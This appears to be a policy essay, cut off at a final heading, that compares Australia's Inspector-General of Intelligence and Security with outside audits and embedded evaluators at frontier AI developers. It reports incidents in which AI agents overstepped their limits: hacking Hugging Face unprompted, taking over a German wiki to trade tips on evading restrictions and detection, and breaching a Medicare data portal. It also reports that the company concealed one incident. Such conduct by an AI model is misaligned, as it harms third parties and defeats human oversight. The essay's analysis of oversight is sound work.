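# Inspectors-general of intelligence as a model for independent audits of frontier AI developers

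## The Australian office and the audits AI developers now accept

An act of parliament creates the post of Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security in Australia and sets its powers. The office has existed since 1987. The Inspector-General checks whether the country's intelligence agencies obey the law, respect human rights and behave with propriety, a standard that goes further than the law. The Inspector-General reads secret records, opens formal investigations when something looks wrong, and reports to the ministers in charge of the agencies.

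Companies that build the most capable AI models also do important work that outsiders cannot see. In the autumn of 2026, two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI, began letting outside researchers in to check that work. The researchers are there by agreement and have no statutory right of access. The Australian design has been in use for almost forty years, and the question is how much of it would carry over to an independent body that audits AI developers.

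### The problem Justice Hope had to solve

An intelligence agency regularly does things that would be illegal if an ordinary person did them. It follows people, listens to their calls and copies their files. This is lawful only if the agency has a warrant or some other statutory power and stays within it. In most areas of government, a citizen who doubts that officials are acting lawfully can sue, ask for the documents or go to a newspaper.

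In *The Role of the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security*, a lecture for Monash University, Christopher Jessup (2024), who held the office at the time, explains why these routes mostly fail for intelligence. People under surveillance generally do not know it, so they do not sue. If one did find out, a court could hardly hear the case in open session, because the dispute would be about a secret operation. The Freedom of Information Act exempts six of the agencies altogether. The usual statute for challenging government decisions in court does not cover decisions under the agencies' main governing acts, though a tribunal can review security assessments by ASIO, the domestic security service. Agency staff who disclose secrets risk severe penalties, so the press gets little information.

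Justice Robert Hope led a royal commission, a formal public inquiry, into the agencies, and the government received five of its reports in December 1984. In the report on ASIO, Hope asked for "an independent person with power to maintain a close scrutiny" of the service and to look into complaints. This person would assure the Attorney-General, and through the Attorney-General parliament and the public, that ASIO was behaving properly and within its charter. Hope wanted the inquiries to cover whether ASIO complied with the law, acted properly, and had appropriate and effective internal procedures. The commission's general report extended the idea to ASIS, which collects intelligence abroad, and to the signals agency that later became ASD. Hope did not ask for the same broad inquiry function over the forerunners of two other agencies, DIO and ONI.

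Parliament passed the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security Act (the IGIS Act) in 1986, and it came into force on 1 February 1987. Jessup describes the resulting powers as, in effect, powers to audit the agencies, and says the office must itself use them in secret. The public still does not see the records, but somebody outside the agency has seen them.

The office does this mainly through inquiries and inspections. An inquiry is a formal investigation in which the Inspector-General can make people hand over documents and answer questions on oath. It can follow a minister's request or a complaint, or the Inspector-General can start one unprompted (an "own-motion" inquiry). Inspections are routine reviews of an agency's records and activities, usually on a programme the agency knows in advance, and they take up most of the office's working time.

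### Ten agencies, after a long wait

The IGIS Act determines which agencies the office regularly oversees, and for years it left out some of the agencies in the government's National Intelligence Community. In 2017 an independent review recommended that the Inspector-General oversee all ten. The Strategist's *Still no inspector-general oversight for key Australian intelligence agencies* (2020) found that four were still excluded. By the time of Jessup's lecture, the office oversaw two of those four, the Australian Criminal Intelligence Commission and the Australian Federal Police, but only for their activities under network activity warrants.

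On 30 July 2025 the government introduced a bill to close the gap, according to the Parliamentary Library's *Bills Digest No. 15, 2025-26* (2025). The bill became the Parliament of Australia's *Strengthening Oversight of the National Intelligence Community Act 2025* (2025), which received royal assent on 4 December 2025. The schedule that widens the remit took effect on 4 June 2026 and replaced the old definition of "intelligence agency" with one that names all ten agencies.

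| Agency | Main work | Covered before June 2026 | Covered now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO) | Threats to security, such as espionage, sabotage and foreign interference | Yes | Yes |
| Australian Secret Intelligence Service (ASIS) | Foreign intelligence | Yes | Yes |
| Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) | Signals intelligence | Yes | Yes |
| Australian Geospatial-Intelligence Organisation (AGO) | Imagery and mapping | Yes | Yes |
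| Defence Intelligence Organisation (DIO) | Assessments for defence | Yes | Yes |
| Office of National Intelligence (ONI) | Leading and evaluating the other agencies, advising the prime minister | Yes | Yes |
| Australian Criminal Intelligence Commission (ACIC) | Criminal intelligence | Network activity warrants only | Yes |
| Australian Federal Police (AFP) | Federal policing | Network activity warrants only | Intelligence functions |
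| Australian Transaction Reports and Analysis Centre (AUSTRAC) | Financial intelligence | No | Intelligence functions |
| Department of Home Affairs | Immigration, borders and domestic security policy | No | Intelligence functions |

The last row is the least certain because Home Affairs is a large department, and a separate regulation has to define which of its functions count as intelligence. The Parliament of Australia's *Advisory report on the Strengthening Oversight of the National Intelligence Community Bill* (2025) calls for a clear definition that is amended promptly whenever the department is reorganised.

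The Strategist's *The SONIC Bill* describes the bill as the most significant reform of Australian intelligence oversight since Hope's royal commissions. The bill came eight years after the recommendation. An overseer that works from a statutory list can do little about a body missing from the list until parliament amends it. This problem would be worse for a law on AI audits, because the group of leading developers changes much faster than a group of government departments.

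### Oversight and accountability

The Inspector-General helps ministers oversee the agencies and, through ministers, gives parliament and the public some assurance about them. Jessup thinks it misdescribes this job to say, as people sometimes do, that the agencies are "accountable" to the Inspector-General. Reports go to agency heads and ministers, who decide whether, when and how far to act on them, however strongly worded the conclusions are. The Inspector-General's reading of the law does not bind the agency either.

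The Inspector-General also does not judge whether an operation was a good idea. If an agency decides that following a certain person has intelligence value, the office does not question that decision, but it is concerned with whether the agency had a valid warrant. Nor does the office clear operations in advance. It may point out a legal restriction that seems to apply, but it will not tell an agency that a plan raises no problems, because its approval would compromise its judgement if somebody later questioned what happened.

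This makes the office weaker than its title suggests. Its influence depends on a minister above the agency who reads the report and can direct the agency. Anyone who wants to copy the office for AI companies has to say who would take the minister's role.

### What AI developers keep to themselves

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains models at or near the limit of current capability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best. Much of what such a company does to find and limit risk happens internally. Staff test unfinished models, monitor what AI agents do on the company's own machines, guard against theft, deal with incidents and decide whether to go ahead. Outsiders see the released product and whatever the company chooses to publish about the rest. Brundage and colleagues point out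 that someone reading a published test result often cannot tell exactly how the company ran the test, whether the result holds more generally, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for companies to withhold information: some of it could be useful to malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. The first is close to an intelligence agency's own reason for secrecy, but the second is an ordinary concern with trade secrets, and Hope did not have to deal with anything like it. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details should stay confidential. But the company holding the information also decides which reason applies to it, and nobody outside can check.

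Events in 2026 made this harder to accept. In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, without being asked to. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that researchers later found an earlier incident, which OpenAI had kept quiet about. Its agents had taken over a German programming wiki, made more than 15,000 edits and turned it into a message board for swapping tips on how to evade restrictions and detection. Outsiders could discover this incident because it happened on somebody else's website, but they would have no such trail to follow if an incident stayed inside the company.

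Until recently, outside testers mostly worked on a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and the danger may lie as much in the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use and what staff do when a monitor flags something, as in the model. Apollo, a safety lab, was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published this, so it had a stake in the conclusion. But a test just before release does come too late to catch what a model did in the months before.

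Some evidence also suggests that reviewers who see private material reach conclusions the company would not have chosen. Early in 2026 Anthropic published an argument that catastrophic risk from its model Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, examined the argument with the help of non-public documents. METR wrote in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that it did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. The risk may still be low, since METR was judging the argument. But METR published this criticism of a company that had shared the documents voluntarily, which is evidence against the idea that voluntary audits can only produce favorable findings. METR was still relying on what Anthropic had decided to share. Anthropic also gave METR an unredacted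 version of its separate report on sabotage risk for the same model (METR 2026).

Brundage and colleagues want to make such reviews a regular practice. In what they call "frontier AI auditing", a third party rigorously verifies a developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards, using deep and secure access to non-public information. They want audits to cover the whole organisation, including how it makes safety decisions, which is much closer to an Inspector-General's work than testing a single model.

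### The pledges of September 2026 and what followed

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower AI development. A few days earlier Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, had resigned with a public warning that the two companies were gambling with people's lives. In the essay, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) mentions offices, access badges and company laptops. The team would verify that the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of models and their training processes. Alignment means, roughly, that a model does what its developers intend. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called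 the proposal a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would follow suit.

Such people are called embedded evaluators. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes them as working inside the company, where they observe models during training, follow decisions about building and releasing them, and speak directly to employees. Anthropic acknowledges in the same announcement that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

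Anthropic named its partners first, announcing a partnership with Accenture, a consulting firm, on 18 September. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work, which includes attacking models to find their weaknesses and testing their safeguards. On 15 October Anthropic said a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access; EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) puts the team at six. The October announcement also listed SecureBio as an evaluator and mentioned early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. By then Anthropic had signed a White House accord in which companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

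OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations for a pilot:

- Apollo Research has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out the aim, which is to find out whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them, or their successors, aligned and under control.
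- METR is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review the tests that OpenAI itself uses to detect deception and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, is to help monitor and debug training runs.

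Observers disagree about how far this honours Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations and thinks OpenAI may well have met its commitments under the White House accord, but says the pilot falls short of employee-level access. Researchers who spoke to NPR made the same complaint. OpenAI replied, in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that there are no standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The strongest evidence comes from Transluce, one of the four assessors, which negotiated the terms and had no obvious reason to play them down. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes access to internal information that outside evaluators have not generally had, but says this is "not comparable"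 to employee-level or employee-like access.

When a company makes a promise on social media, it decides what keeping that promise means. The Inspector-General has statutory authority to demand access and to report whether or not the agency agrees, and no embedded evaluator has such authority. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) now proposes writing embedded evaluators into legislation.

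The new evaluators only partly fit Jessup's description of an overseer. Like the Inspector-General, they examine and report, and others decide what to do. But an AI company has no minister above it to receive the findings, so they go to the company and, after any redactions it is entitled to, to the public. The evaluators also judge the quality of the work itself, which the Inspector-General does not. Transluce's whole task is to assess how good OpenAI's tests are. Goodfire is even further from the Australian model. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make improvements, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may do more for safety than a critical report would, but it is the kind of involvement that Jessup's office avoids, because someone who helped to fix a training run is badly placed to judge it afterwards.

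People who write about AI audits have mostly looked elsewhere for a model. Amodei cites the supervisors who work inside banks, and Brundage and colleagues want a body like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit American companies. The comparison with the Inspector-General draws on the records of the Australian office and the AI industry, not on a published proposal to copy the office. It is worth making because the Inspector-General has to vouch for work that stays secret afterwards. Financial auditors have this difficulty to a lesser degree, since anyone can read a listed company's accounts once an auditor has signed them.

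## The legal mandate over agencies and over private companies

The Inspector-General can insist on seeing a secret file because parliament made the rules for both the office and the agencies it reviews. One act creates the office, and other acts govern most of the agencies. ASIO has a statute from 1979, ASIS and ASD come under the Intelligence Services Act 2001, and ONI got its own act in 2018. AGO and DIO are parts of the Defence Department. If parliament decides that an outsider should read their files, the agencies have no grounds to object. A company is better placed to resist because it owns its records, can go to court over a demand it thinks unlawful, and may have its headquarters in another country.

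### The minister above the agency

The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security Act 1986* (1986), as compiled in September 2023, gives every agency a "responsible Minister", usually the one who administers the statute that created the agency. The Inspector-General must tell this minister before opening an inquiry, offer the minister a chance to discuss any report that criticises the agency, and send the minister the final version. If the agency's head then does too little, the Inspector-General can discuss the matter with the minister and write a further report, which goes to the Attorney-General.

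One drawback of relying on ministers in this way is that the Inspector-General cannot investigate a minister's actions, except as needed to check whether an agency followed the minister's directions or whether certain directions to ASIO were justified. If a minister and an agency are both at fault, the office can mostly examine only the agency's part.

### Companies as witnesses

During an inquiry, the Inspector-General may send a written notice to any "person" who seems able to help, inside or outside government, and the Act makes clear that this includes companies. The recipient must produce documents, answer in writing, or attend and answer questions on oath. Recipients cannot refuse because another law requires secrecy or because they might incriminate themselves, though prosecutors can rarely use the answers against the person who gave them. The Act overrides the government's claims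 to legal privilege but not a private company's, so a company could presumably still withhold its lawyers' advice.

The penalties are small. An individual who refuses without a reasonable excuse risks six months in prison, but a company risks only a fine of 50 penalty units, which was A$16,500 at the rate set in November 2024. A government contractor would worry more about losing its next contract, but for a frontier AI developer without government contracts, the fine would be negligible.

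The power of entry is narrower. For an inquiry, the Inspector-General may enter places that a Commonwealth agency occupies, after notifying the agency's head. For an inspection, the Inspector-General may enter "any premises", but only to inspect an intelligence agency, and has a right to see only that agency's documents. This could plausibly allow an inspector to enter a contractor's data centre that holds agency files, but it would not entitle the inspector to read the contractor's own files.

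The Inspector-General can therefore take evidence from a company during an inquiry but cannot inquire into the company's own conduct. Suppose ASD used a commercial AI model to sort intercepted messages. The Inspector-General could ask the developer how the model behaved when ASD used it, because the answer bears on ASD's conduct. Investigating whether the developer had trained the model safely would be outside the office's functions.

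### What AI laws compel

Governments have only begun to write a comparable mandate over AI developers. Several laws now require developers to disclose information, but of the instruments below, only the enacted Illinois law requires regular outside audits, and that requirement does not begin until 2028.

| Instrument | Developers covered | Status in December 2026 | Does it compel an outside audit? |
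|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply above $500 million in yearly revenue | In force since January 2026 | No, only disclosure |
| New York, RAISE Act | Closely similar thresholds | Takes effect in January 2027 | No, only disclosure |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Same computing threshold; audit applies above $500 million in yearly revenue | Takes effect in January 2027, audit duty in January 2028 | Yes, every year |
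| EU AI Act | General-purpose models; presumes "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 | No regular audit, but the AI Office can evaluate a model itself |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Two tiers, by revenue and AI spending over three years | Bill, referred to two House committees in July 2026 | It would, with continuous assessment of the largest developers |
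| White House accord | Six companies that signed | Signed in September 2026 | Neither audit nor disclosure; the companies promise audits |

In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required a yearly audit. The state set the pattern in September 2025 with SB 53, which instead requires a large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. The developer must also report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office and send it quarterly summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither SB 53 nor the EU's code of practice for AI developers specifies what information about internal use a developer has to give.

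The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face did not trigger mandatory reporting, because SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly, around death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026). OpenAI agreed to the only outside investigation, in which three researchers spent six days at its offices on seven questions settled beforehand. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report.

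New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and later amended, resembles SB 53 except that it places an oversight office inside the state's Department of Financial Services. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common template for all three states, and DLA Piper (2026) finds the laws very similar except for Illinois's audit provisions.

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls the audit a significant step beyond the other two states. Under the Act, the developer hires an outside auditor with access to experts in frontier-model safety. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor gets whatever material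 the job reasonably requires, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published, but the developer may require the auditor to read it on site and may restrict note-taking. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own framework, and assesses its internal controls. Within 30 days, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

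The developer also sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General, and if they ask for the report, the law gives them access to it with redactions. Illinois officials therefore see a version redacted by the audited company, whereas an Australian minister would get the Inspector-General's actual findings. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) adds that only the Attorney General can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

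Illinois avoids the problem Australia had with its list of agencies, because a company that crosses the thresholds comes under the law automatically, without a new act or an eight-year wait. From January 2027, a large developer must also file a disclosure statement and pay a fee before it may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, so officials will at least know which companies the law covers.

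The EU's AI Act instead gives enforcement powers over general-purpose models to the European Commission, which acts through its AI Office. The office can demand documents, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may extend to source code. It can require a developer to reduce a serious risk or take a model off the market, and the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This resembles an own-motion inquiry more than a yearly audit, because the Commission can investigate on its own initiative but has no fixed schedule for doing so. But the Act applies mainly to models on the EU market, so a model that a company uses only inside its American offices is much harder to reach.

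### The FRONTIER Act and the White House accord

The most ambitious American proposal, the FRONTIER Act, is still a bill. Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records the bill's introduction on 23 July and its referral to two House committees. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

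Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly audit much like the one in Illinois. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also have to retain an "independent verification organization", a private body that the Commerce Department licenses. The verifier would continuously assess whether the developer's precautions were adequate, including for models the developer used only internally.

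The verifier would report at least every six months, to the company and to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at the same time. The company would then have 14 days to say how it would act on any recommendations. The verifier would have another seven days to give an opinion on whether that was enough, which would also go to the Under Secretary. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time and, unlike the officials in Illinois, could see the unredacted report on request.

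This partly fills the minister's role. The company would have to respond to the verifier's recommendations, but the bill does not itself require the company to adopt them and leaves regulations to set out when corrective action is mandatory. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days, followed by renewable periods of 90 days. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and people who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years. These powers are far stronger than any the Inspector-General has, but they are for emergencies. An Australian minister can act on a report of sloppy record-keeping, whereas the Secretary would first have to find a present or impending risk that the model would contribute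 to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

The federal bill also defines an incident more broadly than the state laws do. In Illinois, loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Under the federal bill, loss of control is enough, so a developer would probably have had to report something like the Hugging Face attack.

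Parts of the bill would weaken oversight. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them, even though better algorithms may let smaller companies build dangerous models with less computing power. The bill would also stop states from enforcing their own audit requirements. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) describes an earlier draft that limited such a ban to three years, but the introduced bill's ban has no expiry date. The ban would take effect on enactment, while the federal audits could start as late as a year afterward and the verifiers' work even later. If Congress passed the bill in 2027, Illinois could lose its audit some months before the federal one began.

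The White House accord on "Super Intelligence", which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, creates no binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That is a little harsh, since the accord promises outside audits, but a signatory that drops the promise breaks no law. *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) reports that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding.

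### Banks, reactors and "skilled persons"

A state can keep inspectors inside a private company, as some already do in other industries. Banking is the example AI executives mention most. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, assigns teams of examiners full-time to the largest of them. A bank needs a charter to operate, and federal law lets an examiner look into all of its affairs and question its officers under oath. The examiners read loan files and internal reports, talk to staff and take problems to management. If management does not fix the problems, the regulator can order the bank to stop a practice, fine it or remove its executives.

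Most of this stays confidential. The examination report belongs to the regulator, and the bank may not publish it. By contrast, embedded evaluators at AI companies can publish, within limits, but cannot make the company do anything. The Inspector-General is closer to the bank examiner, because the full findings go privately to someone with the authority to act on them.

Nuclear regulation is a closer match for the promise of "employee-like access". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission began stationing resident inspectors at American plants in 1978 and expanded the programme after the accident at Three Mile Island the next year. Under the rules in force in 2025, a plant's operator had to give the inspectors free office space and "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". Staff were not to warn their colleagues that an inspector had arrived. The inspectors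 watch operations, check equipment and records, and report to the commission, which can fine the operator or order a shutdown. The wording closely resembles what Amodei offered METR, but a plant operator cannot withdraw the access if relations deteriorate.

Britain has a method that requires fewer public employees. Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a financial regulator can order a firm to obtain a report from a "skilled person", usually an accountant, lawyer or consultant. The regulator sets the scope in a notice to the firm. The firm proposes someone for the regulator to approve, or the regulator makes the appointment itself, and the firm pays in either case. The firm and its suppliers must cooperate, and a court can compel the suppliers to help. The contract must allow the skilled person to speak directly to the regulator. The report goes to the regulator,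 which decides what the firm has to put right.

The British method may be the most useful of the three for AI. Governments are short of people who can examine a frontier model, and this method lets a regulator bring in outside experts without letting the company choose the questions. The extra assessments in the FRONTIER Act would work similarly. They would also suit the kind of incident that has caused the most alarm in 2026, where something specific has gone wrong and an official wants an answer to a question the company would rather not ask.

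But all these arrangements depend on a licence. Banks, reactor operators and British financial firms accept intrusive supervision because they cannot lawfully do business without permission, which the regulator can restrict or withdraw. No American law requires a developer to get approval before training a frontier model. The registrations in Illinois and in the federal bill involve a filing and a fee, but no judgement that the company is fit to operate.

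In the United States, the need for warrants could also limit a government inspectorate's right of entry. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant to enter a business that objects, except in industries with a long history of close regulation. It is doubtful that AI development would qualify for this exception. Requiring the company to hire and admit an auditor, as Illinois does, avoids some of the problem.

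### When the developer is abroad

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government did not find out until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and the government began planning tighter rules. Goyal and colleagues list the breach and the Hugging Face attack among the events that prompted calls for better independent oversight.

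The Inspector-General would have limited power in such a case. Under the IGIS Act, as compiled by the Office of Parliamentary Counsel, the prime minister can ask for an inquiry into an "intelligence or security matter" concerning any Commonwealth agency, including one that does no intelligence work, and the Inspector-General must comply. The Act applies outside Australia, so the Inspector-General could then address a notice to OpenAI as a "person" with relevant information. But "security" is defined as in ASIO's statute, and covers threats such as espionage, sabotage and foreign interference. An AI agent that strayed into a government website while working on an unrelated task fits that definition poorly. American courts also do not normally enforce other countries' criminal fines, and the fine here is only A$16,500.

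Other Australian laws reach further but were written for different problems. The Privacy Act covers foreign companies that do business in Australia, and the Information Commissioner can investigate them without waiting for a complaint, but only where personal information is involved. The federal offences of unauthorised access to computers apply when the damage is in Australia, but they depend largely on what a person intended or knew. Here the intruder was a program, and its makers may have known nothing about the intrusion until later.

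American law is unlikely to fill the gap for the Australian government. Illinois law allows officials to pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. Under the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, reports would go to the Under Secretary and to state attorneys general who opt in. Neither names foreign governments as recipients, even when an AI agent has broken into their computers.

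Australia could instead make its rules a condition of doing business in the country, as the EU does. The EU AI Act applies to developers that offer a model in the EU, wherever they are based, and requires foreign developers to appoint a representative there to deal with the authorities. An Australian version could require a company to notify the government promptly whenever its agent breaks into an Australian system, and let a regulator commission a skilled person's report at the company's expense.

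Australia's experience with social media suggests that a country can regulate foreign technology companies, within limits. In 2021 Facebook removed news from its Australian service for about a week in protest at a bill that would have made it pay publishers, and the government amended the bill. Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s, which carries fines of up to A$49.5 million, took effect in December 2025, and the big American platforms began closing accounts despite their objections. An AI developer might withdraw its products rather than open its training records to a country with 28 million people, but it would probably not leave over a duty to report break-ins.

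### Public or private auditors

A legal mandate does not settle whether public bodies or private firms should do the auditing. The Inspector-General's office is entirely public, while the American audit proposals rely on private firms. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, looked for a general rule for this choice by comparing nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries, including aviation, nuclear cyber security and company accounts. For each regime, they asked who designed the audit, who collected the evidence and who judged it.

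Public bodies tend to do more of the auditing when the information is sensitive, when a company's claims are expensive to check, when the risks are poorly understood and when outsiders could suffer serious harm. In aviation, they are heavily involved in collecting evidence, judging it and supervising auditors. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence under public supervision. Stein and colleagues think safety-critical tests of advanced AI are more like the aviation case, so public bodies should take part in them directly, especially when the tests look inside a model instead of just observing its answers. Private firms under public oversight could handle simpler tests of a model's outputs, as well as audits of governance and security, which are well established elsewhere.

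Their study describes which industries use public auditors but, as they acknowledge, does not measure whose audits work better. The pattern might reflect history or lobbying as much as good sense. Still, the reasons they give are persuasive for AI: the information is dangerous if it leaks, and the people at risk are not the ones paying for the audit. The same reasons would also explain why countries would be unlikely to leave the review of their spies to an accounting firm.

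Brundage and colleagues give private auditors a larger role. They doubt that governments alone have the technical expertise, staff and speed to keep up with the industry, and they note that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under strict terms. They want a non-profit to oversee the auditors. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and its standards would need final government approval. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a developer to shop around for a lenient auditor. Several of the contributors work for organisations that would do such audits, including METR, Apollo and Transluce, so they have an interest in private auditors getting this role. They may still be right about expertise, which is scarce in government and better paid outside it.

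The two positions are closer than they look. Both involve private firms and public supervision, and Robert Trager of Oxford contributed to both papers. They differ mainly over who should examine the inside of a dangerous model and whether a government can hire enough people to do it. A government tester would also need protection from the government of the day, which is less of a problem for private auditors.

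The FRONTIER Act mostly follows the private model. A verifier could lose its licence if models it had assessed turned out to be inadequately safe, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This exception rewards candour, but it may also encourage long reports that list every conceivable fault. The bill would also shield verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except claims for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. The sponsors seem unsure that enough independent verifiers will exist, since the bill would require Congress's audit office to report every year on the verifier market's capacity and its independence from the AI industry.

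Private staff could do much of an Inspector-General's work if a public officer chose the questions and received the full answers. British regulators already work this way with skilled persons. The Illinois law doesn't give the state the power to choose the questions or receive the full answers. Developers there will choose and pay their own auditors without needing approval, and neither Stein and colleagues nor Brundage and colleagues recommend relying on this arrangement alone.

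## Appointment, removal and money

Australian intelligence agencies have no say in who becomes Inspector-General, and their heads cannot dismiss the Inspector-General or cut the office's budget over a report they dislike. An AI developer that hires its own auditor can hire a different one next year. But the agencies are part of the government, which also chooses the Inspector-General, so the IGIS Act has to protect the office from ministers too, which it does well in some respects and poorly in others.

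### How the Inspector-General gets and keeps the job

The Governor-General, who represents the Crown and acts on the government's advice, appoints the Inspector-General. Before the government recommends anyone, the prime minister must consult the Leader of the Opposition, who can object but has no veto. The Act, as compiled in 2023, bars the appointment of the head or deputy head of an intelligence agency, or anyone whose last job was one of those. A former ASIO chief who had since held a job outside intelligence would be eligible, as would a middle-ranking ASIO officer who came straight from the service.

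An appointment lasts at most five years, and nobody can be appointed more than twice. The independent Remuneration Tribunal sets the salary, so a minister cannot lower it as a punishment.

The Governor-General may dismiss an Inspector-General for misbehaviour or for physical or mental incapacity, and must dismiss one who becomes bankrupt or fails to declare interests without a reasonable excuse. A full-time Inspector-General can also lose the job for doing outside paid work without the Attorney-General's approval, or for being absent without leave for 14 days in a row or 28 days in a year. None of these grounds covers embarrassing the government, so a minister who wanted to remove an Inspector-General over a report would have to allege misbehaviour and might have to defend the allegation in court.

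The government may also appoint a serving judge, to whom none of these grounds applies. The Governor-General can remove such an appointee only after they stop being a judge, and the government can dismiss a federal judge only if both houses of parliament ask for it.

Ministers have some influence over what the office investigates. The Inspector-General must carry out any inquiry the prime minister requests within the office's functions, so a prime minister could in principle leave a small office little time for inquiries of its own. But ministers cannot tell the Inspector-General how to conduct an inquiry or what to conclude, and nobody can sue the Inspector-General for damages over something done in good faith.

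The Inspector-General runs a separate public service agency, hires its staff, and can engage consultants and borrow people from other organisations. A minister is involved only when the Inspector-General wants to employ somebody from outside for a single inquiry and delegate formal powers to that person. The responsible minister must first be satisfied that the inquiry needs the extra person and that the candidate has the right expertise, which gives the minister a small say in who carries out what may be a sensitive investigation.

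Parliament funds the office each year through the federal budget, and the Inspector-General controls how the money is spent. The agencies have no say in the amount, but ministers do, because they draft the budget. A government that wanted a weaker overseer could cut the office's funding without having to prove misbehaviour.

### The Attorney-General and the second term

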